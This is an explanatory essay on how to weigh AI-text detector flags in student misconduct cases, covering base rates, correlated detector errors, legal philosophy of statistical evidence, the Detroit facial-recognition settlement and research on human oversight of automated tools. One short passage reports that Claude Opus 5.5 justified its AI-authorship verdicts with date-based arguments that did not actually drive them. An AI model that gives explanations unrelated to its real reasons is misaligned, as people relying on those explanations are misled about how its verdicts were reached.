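The calculation changes if the errors cluster on certain writers. Suppose 5% of honest students write in a way that triggers the detector on a fifth of their essays, and the detector never flags the other honest students. The average false-positive rate is still 1%, but only about 5% of honest students ever get a flag, and they average eight each. A panel might treat eight flags as overwhelming evidence, even though the way the student writes could have caused all of them.

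The mistake has put an innocent person in prison. A British jury convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two baby sons after the paediatrician Roy Meadow gave the chance of one natural sudden death in a family like hers as 1 in 8,543. He multiplied that figure by itself to get 1 in 73 million for two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the deaths were probably not independent, because genes or surroundings may make such deaths more likely in some families. An appeal court later reversed the conviction. A misconduct panel that multiplies 1% by 1% would put the chance of false flags on two given essays by the same student at 1 in 10,000, when in the clustered example it is 1 in 500.

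False flags clustered little among the admissions essays, but they can cluster strongly elsewhere. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran an openly available version of Pangram on web pages from before 2022 and found that its false flags clustered within websites (*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*). They suspect that the detector was reacting to the sites' templates.

Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, argues that some clustering of false positives is unavoidable. Each student has a personal false-positive rate, which is high if the student's writing resembles AI text. Garland measures how far a student's writing is from AI text with total variation distance, which runs from 0 if the two sources produce texts with identical probabilities to 1 if no text could come from both. No detector's flag rates on the two sources can differ by more than this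 distance. A detector that flags 80% of AI texts must therefore flag at least 75% of the honest work of any student within 0.05 of AI writing. If a tenth of students are that close, the average false-positive rate across all students is at least 7.5%.

The mathematics is sound, but the tenth is only an illustration. Garland supports it partly with the 2023 study of TOEFL essays. The detectors in that study may have been poor, and Garland concedes elsewhere that one classifier's failure does not prove that two kinds of writing overlap. By the same bound, if a detector catches 85% of AI essays and wrongly flags 0.3% of human ones, at most about 0.4% of students can be within 0.05 of AI writing. The detector would flag at least 80% of this small group's honest essays, but the average error rate would not show this.

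### Adding a second detector

A professor who doubts one flag may run the essay through another detector. What the new result adds depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the result is if AI wrote the essay as it is if a person did. A flag from a detector that catches 85% of AI essays and wrongly flags 1% of human ones has a ratio of 0.85/0.01, or 85. Bayes' theorem then takes a simple form:

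odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before it

If AI wrote 200 of 10,000 essays, the odds that it wrote any given essay are 1 to 49 before testing. One flag multiplies those odds by 85, giving 85 to 49, or a 63% chance that AI wrote the essay.

Suppose detectors A and B both have these error rates. If their errors are independent, a flag from B multiplies the odds by 85 again. But if B was trained on similar texts and reacts to the same features, it may flag 80% of the human essays that A wrongly flagged and 95% of the AI essays that A caught. B's flag then multiplies the odds by only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2.

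| Result | AI-written essays | Human-written essays | Share AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 170 | 98 | 63% |
| A and B flag, independent errors | 145 | 1 | 99% |
| A and B flag, shared errors | 162 | 78 | 67% |

B's overall error rates are the same in both cases, so the professor can't tell from any vendor's accuracy figure which row applies. To find that out, someone has to measure how often B flags human texts that A has wrongly flagged.

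The detectors in the 2023 TOEFL study clearly shared errors. Schnell notes that all seven flagged 18 of the 91 human-written essays. With an average false-positive rate of 61.3%, all seven would have flagged at most about three essays if their errors had been independent. Those 18 essays were unusually predictable to a language model, and several early detectors relied on predictability. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the essays looked more human to the detectors, and the average rate fell to 11.6%.

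Detectors that work in different ways may share fewer errors. Visokay and colleagues compared the open Pangram model, which was trained on labelled examples, with a version of Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is. Of 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022, both detectors flagged 5,278, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. This is strong evidence that the pair's errors are close to independent on web pages, but the result may not carry over to essays if templates caused many of the open model's false flags.

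Visokay and colleagues excluded a third detector, the commercial Pangram 4, from their main estimate because including it would count the same evidence twice. Pangram 4 comes from the same developer as the open model, and on one benchmark it missed 36% of the AI texts that the open model missed, but only 4% of those the open model caught. But the two did not seem to share false positives. Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 old pages, and neither was among the 1,593 that the open model flagged.

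A general measure of agreement cannot show whether two detectors make the same errors. Karr and colleagues report that Pangram and GPTZero agreed moderately on the 2013 to 2015 abstracts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50. But that figure covers both the original abstracts and their AI rewrites. Two perfect detectors would agree on every one of these texts and share no errors. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the originals, so the study has no false positives to compare.

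### Detector verdicts as a defence

An accused author may respond with another detector's verdict, as Newby's parents did. In the example above, 63% of the essays that A flagged were AI-written. Among those that A flagged and B cleared, the share falls to 21% if the two detectors' errors are independent and 30% if they are shared. A conflicting verdict can therefore be a good reason to doubt a flag, if somebody has measured the second detector's error rates on similar texts.

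A verdict from an untested tool may mean nothing. A detector that rarely flags anything, like some of those Park and colleagues ran, will clear an innocent author but may be just as likely to clear a guilty one.

Either side can also try several detectors and report only the results that help its case. If an author runs an AI-written essay through five independent detectors that each miss 15% of such essays, there is a 56% chance that at least one will clear it. If an accuser runs an honest essay through five independent detectors that each have a 1% false-positive rate, there is about a 5% chance that at least one will flag it. Anyone who presents such results should disclose every detector they tried. A university could avoid the problem by deciding which detectors it will accept before it has a case.

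### Whether a high probability is enough

A flag with a positive predictive value of 90% seems to easily meet the balance of probabilities, which is also the standard civil courts usually apply. But philosophers of law have argued since the 1970s about cases in which a high probability does not seem to justify a finding against anyone.

In L. Jonathan Cohen's 1977 example, 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 have paid. The organisers sue one spectator, with no other evidence on either side. The probability that this person got in without paying is 50.1%, so the organisers should win on the balance of probabilities. They could then win against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid. In Charles Nesson's criminal version, 24 of 25 prisoners in a yard kill a guard, and nobody can tell which prisoner took no part. The probability that any one of them is guilty is 96%, but convicting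 him on that figure alone still seems wrong.

University admissions now provide a real example of the rodeo case. At the strict setting that Isley and colleagues chose, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 56.1% of the 2025 applicants. An applicant picked at random had therefore, more likely than not, broken the programme's ban on AI, and an official could conclude this without opening the applicant's file. If the official calculated separate figures for international and domestic applicants, only the international figure would exceed 50%, so the same reasoning would find every international applicant guilty but no domestic ones.

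Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that such evidence lacks a causal connection to the particular case. If a witness says that a blue bus hit a pedestrian, its colour normally helped to cause the testimony. But a company's share of the buses on that route would be the same whichever bus was involved. The rodeo is harder for this account, because a spectator who did not pay is one of the 501 and so helped to produce the statistic.

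Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, compare a witness who is about 70% reliable with a statistic that makes it equally probable that the bus was blue. Courts will accept the witness but not the statistic. Their explanation is sensitivity, which Enoch and Fisher (2015), in *Sense and “Sensitivity”*, treat as a condition of knowledge. A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it if it had been false. If the bus had been red, the witness would probably not have called it blue. If the spectator had paid, the organisers would still have had nearly the same figures and drawn the same conclusion. In practice, a court that punished spectators on the headcount would also give nobody a reason to buy a ticket.

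Other writers dispute the explanation or the intuition behind it. Michael Pardo argues that the law should focus on safety, where a belief is safe if it could not easily have been false. Enoch and Spectre (2019), in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, defend their account against him but remain sceptical that theories of knowledge should determine legal policy. In *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, which returns to their 2012 proposal, they warn against "knowledge fetishism", where a court might accept more wrong verdicts merely so that the right ones count as knowledge.

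Shaviro, in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, suggests that the only difference may be how visible the risk is. Nesson's figures show a 4% chance of convicting the wrong person. An eyewitness may be wrong more often, but nobody puts a number on it. Krauss (2022), in *Statistical Evidence*, goes further and argues that statistics can be enough for a conviction or a finding of liability. Ross, in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, responds to the complaint that any numerical standard creates an arbitrary cut-off by arguing that almost every standard of proof has one, and that probabilities only make it explicit.

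### Whether a flag is like the rodeo statistic

A flag is better evidence than the headcount because the detector examined the student's own essay. If a model wrote the essay, the model's choice of words helped cause the flag, which provides the causal connection Thomson wanted. A flag from a good detector is usually also sensitive, meaning that the detector would probably not have flagged the essay if the student had written it.

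The base rate, by contrast, describes what other students did. The likelihood ratio shows how much a finding depends on it. A flag from the detector with a ratio of 85 raises the probability from 10% to 90%, so the finding rests mostly on the flag. GPT-5 Nano, the chatbot model that Karr and colleagues tested, had a ratio of only about 1.4. If AI wrote 45% of a university's essays, a flag from it would raise the probability to 53%. That would satisfy the balance of probabilities, but the case against the student would rest almost entirely on what other students did. A panel should therefore look at the likelihood ratio as well as the final probability.

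A flag is also weaker evidence against a student whose own style triggers the detector, since the essay would have been flagged whether or not the student used AI. The panel can test for this by running the detector on several essays that the student wrote under supervision. If it flags them too, its flag on the disputed essay is very weak evidence. If it flags none of them, the case against the student is only slightly stronger. Ten unflagged essays rule out a false-positive rate above about 26% for that student with 95% confidence, but the rate could still be far above average.

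Shaviro's point still counts in favour of using error rates. A tutor who decides by instinct may be wrong more than one time in ten, and nobody would know. But a university that punishes on a 90% probability can foresee that about one in ten of the students it punishes will be innocent. It would need a strong reason to accept that when it could have learned more. Ross counts a case as purely statistical when statistics are the only support for something the accuser must prove. The rodeo's organisers are in that position because Cohen's example rules out any other evidence, whereas a university is usually in it because it hasn't asked the student how they wrote the essay.

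## Finding evidence that does not come from the tool

Angela Lipps of Tennessee spent about six months in detention over bank thefts in North Dakota after an alleged facial-recognition match, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). Lacsina reports in *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* that bank records helped clear her and that police acknowledged errors in their investigation. The records were independent evidence because the software had not produced them and a resemblance between two faces could not have made them wrong.

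Someone checking a chatbot's answer can usually find independent evidence in a library or database. The best place to check a detector's flag is the record of how the writer worked, though that record is often incomplete.

### Verifying a model's answer

Few people have time to check every statement in a long answer with equal care. This procedure puts the effort where an error would do the most damage:

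1. Split the answer into claims that could be true or false separately.
2. Rank the claims by the harm that an error in each would do.
3. Starting at the top, open the original source for each claim rather than a summary of it.
4. Read enough to confirm that the source says what the answer says, with the same conditions and exceptions.
5. Redo any calculation, using the figures in the source.

Suppose a chatbot tells an employer that a statute entitles a dismissed worker to six weeks' notice, or £4,200 at £700 a week. The answer makes at least four claims, which are that the statute exists, that it covers this worker, that it sets six weeks, and that six times 700 is 4,200. The employer should check the notice period first, because an error there would cost the worker money, while a wrong section number might only embarrass the employer. The multiplication is correct, but the total would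 still be wrong if the statute gave the worker eight weeks.

A link to a source makes checking quicker but does not replace it. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a model that searches a database can go wrong: it can misreport what it found, find the wrong material, or find material that is incorrect. When a user asked the paper's test system why spinach is good for gout, the system looked up gout but not spinach, and the only sign of this was a missing row in a table.

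Lee and colleagues gave five graduate students a chatbot that showed its retrieved facts in tables beside its answers, and planted errors in the process. They saw signs that the students anchored on the chatbot's answers and trusted the tables too readily, so they designed their program to show the evidence before the answer. Six people with food-science experience used the program to trace some discrepancies, but the study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that this order catches more errors. Users had no way to notice a missing fact they did not already know, so finding omissions still takes a separate search.

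Asking the model whether its answer is right is quick but provides weak evidence, as the lawyer in *Mata* found. The model relies on the same training to answer and to confirm, so whatever caused an error can also cause the model to repeat it. If the model confirms false claims nearly as often as true ones, a "yes" does little to show that the answer is right.

Asking again in a new conversation isn't a reliable check. It removes the earlier answer from the text the model works on, but does not change the model's training. A retraction isn't reliable either, because a model can withdraw correct claims when someone questions them. Pasting in the source and asking which passage supports the claim is more useful, because the user can then read that passage.

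### Evidence of how a student wrote an essay

A university investigating a flag can look at drafts, notes, earlier writing and the essay's references, and can talk to the student. Investigators rarely have error rates for any of these, so they have to ask how often an honest student would produce the same evidence.

Many word processors save earlier versions of a document. Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi University Sued Over AI Allegation* expects this record to be among the most powerful kinds of evidence. Hours of typing, with false starts and reordered paragraphs, suggest that the student composed the essay. But a student can retype a chatbot's essay, and the University of Sydney's *False flags and broken trust* warns that common AI tools can generate drafts and revision histories. A long passage that appears all at once may have come from a chatbot or from the student's own notes. Students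 who write by hand, dictate or work offline may have little revision history to show.

Some honest students have no drafts because they wrote the essay in one sitting or saved over each version. The University of Sydney tells staff not to equate missing drafts with guilt, since the university has to prove its case. Missing drafts are somewhat stronger evidence if the assignment required students to keep them and nearly all did, but even then a student may have lost a file. CELT says that documenting the writing process can distract students from the main goals of an assignment. That burden falls on all students, including those who are never accused.

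Recording students' writing with products such as Grammarly Authorship or Turnitin Clarity also reduces their privacy. A detailed log may reveal when a student works, how often they stop, and what they delete. A university can limit this intrusion by letting students keep the log themselves and show only the relevant part if someone questions their essay. It should also accept other evidence from students who refuse the software.

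Notes, annotated readings and library records can show that a student did the research, but not who wrote the sentences. Students who read without taking notes are at a disadvantage because they have less of this evidence. Newby said he spent 15 to 20 hours on his essay and worked with tutors. Plagiarism Today argues that the tutors and any drafts could have confirmed this, but would not have ruled out AI polishing.

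Universities disagree about whether to compare an essay with a student's earlier work. The researcher interviewed in the University of Bremen's *When AI Takes over Authorship, a Line Has Been Crossed* recommends it as a way to notice shifts in style or argument. The University of Sydney says such comparisons do not provide independent verification and may penalise students for improving. Sydney has the stronger case when the newer essay is just more polished, since a tutor, a grammar checker or a year of practice can explain that. TESOL's *(How) Can I Tell If ChatGPT Wrote My Students’ Assignments?* criticises teachers for treating errors as the mark of a real student, which counts against anyone who writes well. Earlier coursework may also contain AI text. An exam answer avoids that problem, but people usually write more roughly under time pressure.

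By talking with the student, an instructor can test whether they understand the essay and remember choices the finished text does not reveal, such as why they dropped a source. Good answers do not prove authorship, because a student can study a chatbot's essay beforehand, and poor answers may be due to nerves, a disability, a second language or the months since submission. Meeting soon after submission and letting the student bring notes would help. CELT advises instructors to say in the syllabus that they may ask students to meet, which should make an invitation less alarming.

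An invented reference is misconduct whatever produced it, but it does not prove AI use, because students also copy faulty references from other people's bibliographies. Nor does a list of real references show that a student worked without AI, since many AI tools now supply real ones. Investigators should look beyond the usual English-language databases before they call a reference invented, or they may wrongly accuse students who rely on obscure or foreign sources.

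### How well readers recognise AI text

Teachers may feel that they can tell when AI wrote an essay. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to rate up to 100 essays each, half of them labelled AI-written, from 1 ("very likely human") to 6 ("very likely AI"). Their ratings had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.75). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen AI essay is rated higher than a randomly chosen human one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

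The average doesn't show the differences between officers, one of whom gave nearly every essay a 2. When an officer's rating fell on the AI side of the scale, it matched the essay's label 67.8% of the time. The sample was split about evenly between AI and human essays, so an officer's suspicion roughly doubled the odds that an essay was AI-written, whereas a flag from a good detector can multiply those odds by 85.

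The labels came from GPTZero, because nobody knew which applicants had used AI. The AUC therefore measures how closely the officers agreed with GPTZero. The study counted officers as wrong when they spotted an AI essay that GPTZero had missed, and as right when they and GPTZero both mistook an essay written without AI for an AI essay.

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid freelancers to judge whether 300 articles were written by people or language models. Half the articles came from American publications and half from language models, and the researchers knew which were which. Four people who rarely used language models, or never used them for writing, did little better than guessing on the 60 articles they saw. They labelled 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones as AI-written, yet rated their confidence at 4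 out of 5. Five people who often used models for writing did far better, and their majority vote was wrong on only one of the 300 articles.

The five readers' vote was more reliable than the individual readers. One reader caught at least 87% of the AI articles in each of the first three batches, then 17% and 0% in two batches from a newer model. Another wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in one batch. A university that relies on a single experienced tutor could get either kind of error. At the study's rate of $2 per article, five readers would cost $10, which is affordable for a disputed essay, but skill at judging magazine and newspaper articles may not carry over to student work.

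Most other studies found much weaker performance. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies and calculated an average accuracy of 58% for application statements, manuscripts and essays. In one exception, two raters of application statements reached 97% and 99%. The review treated the number of raters as the sample size, so even scores this high from two raters could not be clearly distinguished from chance, however many texts each rater judged. *Do teachers spot AI?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) found that neither 89 novice nor 200 experienced teachers could identify ChatGPT's texts among student essays, and that both groups were overconfident.

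In ordinary marking, staff also have to become suspicious before they can investigate. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) submitted AI-written work in five undergraduate psychology modules at a UK university. Markers failed to detect 94% of it, and its grades averaged half a grade boundary above those of real students.

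These findings are compatible if frequent use of language models teaches people what to look for. A university should therefore test its readers on texts of known origin, as it would a detector, before relying on their opinions. Even a skilled reader may share some of a detector's errors, because both rely on the wording.

Language models have also become much better at recognizing AI-written text. In May 2026 the magazine Granta was widely mocked for asking Claude whether AI had written a story in the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. The prize later cleared the author of misconduct. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) argues that models became good enough for this task just a few months later. In its tests, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written texts, the same share as Pangram, and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written texts.

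The explanations such models give for their verdicts may not be the real reasons. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a date in a text showed it was too old to be AI-written. On texts that put human ideas into AI prose, its accuracy about the prose fell from 80% to 35% when it used this argument. Yet when Desai and colleagues changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, at most four of its verdicts on the prose changed. A university should treat a model's verdict as another detector result, however persuasive the explanation. These models can often name a well-known writer from one text, but Opus 5.5 identified none of the unknown writers of 91 stories, so it cannot be expected to confirm that a particular student wrote an essay.

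### How a score contaminates other evidence

Evidence is contaminated when the tool's result has influenced it. A tutor who has seen a detector score of 98% may reread the essay looking for signs of AI and find perfect grammar or formulaic phrases, which many honest essays contain. If the tutor would have agreed with the flag whether or not it was correct, their agreement is not additional evidence that the student used AI.

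Suspicion may also lower an essay's mark. In the admissions experiment, each step towards "very likely AI" was associated with a quality rating about 0.1 points lower on a six-point scale, after adjusting for measured quality and other factors. The officers may have suspected essays because they disliked them, so this does not prove that suspicion caused the lower ratings. The University of Sydney describes a study by Kofinas and colleagues in which markers sometimes downgraded genuine work for being "too perfect".

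A tutor can keep the detector's score from influencing their opinion of an essay by writing that opinion down before seeing the score. Telling a tutor to ignore a score they have already seen does not make their reading independent again, but a colleague can read the essay among several others without knowing which one the detector flagged. The person who interviews the student should not know the score either.

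### The Detroit settlement

Evidence contaminated by a tool's output helped cause wrongful arrests in Detroit. After a theft from a Shinola store in 2018, facial-recognition software returned Robert Williams as a possible match for the thief. BridgeDetroit reports that police then showed six photos to an employee who had seen the theft only on surveillance video. The employee picked Williams, who was innocent.

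The line-up relied on the same resemblance as the software's match, so it was not independent confirmation. The software had searched a database for a face like the one in the video, and anyone choosing the closest face in the line-up was likely to repeat the software's mistake. In Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), Williams's lawyer Philip Mayor calls this "a rigged lineup".

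Since 2019, Detroit's policy had barred police from arresting someone solely because of a facial recognition match. Police could appear to comply by adding a line-up, and they did so in the city's other known wrongful arrests of this kind, according to the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024). In February 2023 they arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed. Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025) reports that a judge later dismissed her lawsuit but called her arrest and time in jail troubling. The ACLU of Maryland says that in most of the known American cases, police had been warned not to rely on the match alone.

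Williams's settlement, attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), closes this gap. Detroit police may not arrest anyone or request a warrant based only on a match and a line-up. They also need independent and reliable evidence. Before a photo line-up, a supervisor must confirm that independent evidence links the suspect to the crime. An officer who does not know which person is the suspect then shows the photos one at a time. The photos may not include an image from the search, and nobody may tell the witness about the match. Only someone who saw the suspect in person may be the witness, which would have excluded the Shinola employee.

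Each report on a match must warn that the result is always false if the real suspect's photo is not in the database. It must also state how many other photos of the matched person the database holds. If the database holds five photos of a man and the search returned only one, that is a reason to doubt the match. The city did not admit liability, and the court can enforce the agreement until June 2028.

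Police now use the software much less, which the department attributes to the new rules. BridgeDetroit reports 28 searches in 2024 and nine in 2025, 91% fewer than in 2023. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) records one lead from the nine searches and no policy violations. These figures do not show whether later arrests were based on better evidence, and the department told BridgeDetroit that it had no data on arrests resulting from the searches. It had completed the audit of past cases that the settlement required but could not immediately provide a summary.

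A university rule that a detector score cannot be the "sole basis" for a finding has the same weakness as Detroit's 2019 policy. A tutor can satisfy it by rereading the flagged essay and calling the prose too smooth. When a university scans thousands of essays, the detector flags those that most resemble AI writing, so a tutor who looks for the same resemblance is likely to agree with it. A better rule would require evidence that does not depend on how the essay sounds.

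### A case file with conflicting evidence

In an invented case, a student whose first language is Portuguese submits an 1,800-word history essay. The university forbids AI-written text, has no rule about translation software, and requires students to have read every work they cite. Its detector flags the essay. Given the detector's error rates and the base rate of AI-written essays, the flag alone makes it 90% likely that AI wrote the essay. The investigators then collect the evidence below.

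| Evidence | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The student typed 1,350 words over four days, with false starts and a deleted section | The student composed most of the essay, unless they staged the process |
| The other 450 words arrived in a single paste | A chatbot, a translation program or another file supplied them |
| Phone notes in Portuguese, dated a week before submission, contain the argument of the pasted passage | The ideas were the student's, and translation explains the paste |
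| One of the 12 references does not exist | The student says that a chatbot suggested it and admits not having looked for it |
| In conversation, the student explains the argument and why they deleted the section | The student knows the essay and how it developed |
| The student's exam answers contain more grammatical errors | Very little, because exams allow less time for correction |
| A second marker, told about the flag, says the essay sounds like AI | Nothing, because the flag contaminated this opinion |

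The panel should not find that AI wrote the essay. If it had, the student would have had to retype most of a chatbot's text over four days, invent the false starts and prepare notes in Portuguese. This is possible, but less likely than the student's account, even though the detector's flag was strong evidence of AI writing. Software probably produced the English wording of the pasted passage, but the rules do not forbid translation.

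Even without the detector, a search for the reference and the student's own admission establish that the student cited a work they had not read.

If the student had deleted the phone notes, the panel would have only the student's word that they had translated the passage. Copying from a chatbot could explain the paste and the flag just as well. If the panel could not tell which account was more likely, it would have to treat AI use in that passage as unproven, because the university has the burden of proof.

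## Organising human review that can overturn the tool

Institutions that use automated tools often promise that a person will make the final decision. This arrangement, known as a human in the loop, protects people from the tool's mistakes only if the reviewer can recognise them and is free to overrule the tool. The panel in the invented essay case could reject the detector's verdict because it had drafts, notes and an interview. A reviewer with only the essay and its score would have had little reason to disagree with the verdict.

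### The case against relying on human oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that none of these requirements reliably protects anyone.

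An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having an official approve every output unread. Even officials with real discretion often use it badly. Police in London who reviewed live facial recognition matches believed three times as many were correct as actually were. Judges in several American jurisdictions frequently override risk scores, but often to detain defendants whom the tool recommended releasing. Documents that call for "meaningful" involvement do not define it. They suggest that reviewers should be able to override the algorithm, understand it and weigh all the evidence, but Green finds that these measures either fail to improve decisions or are very hard to achieve.

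Green also argues that oversight rules make poor tools look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score when sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, so it has to be good enough to justify those changes.

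Oversight can also shift blame. After Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, the department's chief blamed a "horrible investigation" rather than the facial-recognition software. The department's leaders had chosen that software, which the chief himself said was wrong 96% of the time.

Under Green's proposal, an agency could adopt a tool only after publishing evidence that the tool suits the decision and that the planned human review works, and then winning public approval.

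This argument depends partly on the claim that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own. That may be true of predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again, but it is false for a chatbot's citation. A lawyer can confirm in minutes that a case exists, while finding a suitable case might take hours. A detector's flag is harder to assess, but a reviewer can still collect evidence the detector didn't have. Green mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screen reports of child neglect overrode many of an algorithm's errors. They handle the reports, so they may have known things that the score left out.

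Accuracy is also an incomplete measure of a reviewer's work, because some errors do more harm than others. Suppose that punishing an innocent student does ten times as much harm as missing a violation, and let *q* be the probability that a flag is false after the reviewer has seen all the evidence. Overturning the flag does less harm on average when 10*q* is greater than 1 − *q*, or when *q* is above 1/11 (about 9%). A reviewer who follows this rule will overturn many correct flags, so they may be less accurate than the detector but do less harm. This reasoning does not justify the judges' overrides, which put more people in jail.

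These objections do not undermine Green's main demand, that an institution relying on human review to make a tool safe should be able to show that its reviewers catch the tool's errors.

### When a person improves on the tool

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They report differences as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI (*g* = −0.23).

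Most of those systems predate today's chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 70% of people without it. In the 171 results that included AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35).

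AI agents searched for studies, read them and extracted the data for the 2026 review. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage and acknowledge that agreement from a second AI agent does not establish accuracy. The result is still credible because the 2024 review found the same pattern using conventional methods on almost entirely different studies.

The averages combine very different results, depending on whether people or AI are better at the task. In the 2024 review, people working with AI outperformed either alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks.

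| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have no sound basis for choosing between the AI's judgement and their own.

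Rereading an essay to decide whether AI wrote it is like the hotel-review task, since most readers do little better than chance. A tutor who overrides a good detector because of how an essay reads will probably make the verdicts less accurate. Talking to the student and studying the drafts is a different task, because it gives the tutor evidence the detector didn't have. These averages are therefore evidence against asking people to repeat the tool's work, but much weaker evidence about whether to ask them to investigate.

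Dividing the work between people and AI may help. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 review gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance, too few to establish a benefit. In the 2026 review, some division of labour was associated with better results, compared both with people alone (*p* = 0.005) and with the better of people alone or AI alone (*p* = 0.031). Vaccaro and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. A university could use a detector to select essays for a closer look, then have staff find out how the students wrote them.

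### Making people think before they accept an answer

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think before they can accept its answer. A program might ask for the user's own verdict first, delay the AI's suggestion or show it only on request. In one of the experiments that Blanchard and colleagues review, Buçinca and colleagues tested all three designs on 199 people making decisions about nutrition. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when they were simply shown an explanation. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. If an institution makes such a design optional, the people who most need it may turn it off.

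When reviewers record a judgement before seeing the tool's output, an institution can count how often they move towards the tool, and later check how often they should have. Recording a judgement does not stop reviewers from abandoning it. Some of the medical experts who estimated tumour cells before seeing the AI's advice still gave up correct judgements to agree with it.

### Explanations and displayed uncertainty

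Research on AI explanations seems contradictory. The 2024 review found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. The 2026 review found that people gained more from AI that came with explanations (*p* = 0.002). Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and another in which showing people how a model worked made them worse at catching its errors.

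These findings can all be true, because an explanation that makes people more trusting will raise average performance if the AI is usually right. Suppose an AI gives the right answer to 90% of yes-or-no questions, and people accept 80% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. They are correct 77% of the time. If explanations raise both acceptance rates by ten points, people are correct 85% of the time, even though they accept 60% of the wrong answers. This would look like a success in a study that reports only average performance, but a wrongly flagged student would be worse off.

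An explanation is more likely to reduce over-reliance if it makes the answer easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with suggestions from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions when the maze was hard to solve unaided and the explanation was easy to follow. A link to a court's judgment also makes an answer easier to check, because the reader can open it. A detector that highlights the most "AI-like" sentences doesn't help its user check the verdict, because the highlighting doesn't show who wrote them.

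Expressions of doubt can help too. In another experiment by Kim and colleagues, people answering medical questions agreed with the system less and answered more accurately when it used first-person wording such as "I'm not sure, but". Impersonal wording had a weaker effect. But the 2024 review found no significant overall effect from displaying an AI's confidence, and a model's caveats can disappear when a user asks for practical advice. A displayed figure helps only if it is accurate and people understand it. Instead of "98% AI", a university could show how many flags in every hundred are wrong, using an estimate from its own validation.

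General warnings do little. Blanchard and colleagues report that a notice saying "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its advice. Describing where a system tends to fail was more promising and helped people catch errors in three kinds of task. The warning signals that raised doctors' diagnostic scores were also specific, directing attention to particular answers. A notice that a detector often flags human drafts reworded by a model would therefore be more useful than one saying that results may be inaccurate.

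### Training and accountability

People check a tool more carefully when they have seen it fail than when they have only been told that it can. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in 2008 with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process using an automated diagnostic aid. Those who had seen the aid fail in training checked more of the relevant information before accepting a diagnosis, but still not everything they should have. According to Green, other studies also found that training reduces automation bias without eliminating it.

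An organisation can keep seeding errors into the tool's output after staff training ends. Bengio and colleagues mention proposals for "reliance drills", in which an organisation periodically tests whether its staff depend too heavily on AI. Frequent seeded errors may teach staff to distrust a tool that is usually right. The organisation should therefore mix wrong outputs with correct ones in each drill, and tell staff afterwards which were which.

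Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested how accountability affected students using a flight simulator. The students made fewer automation errors when they expected to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. An office that praises reviewers for clearing a backlog makes them accountable for speed instead, so it has no reason to expect the same benefit.

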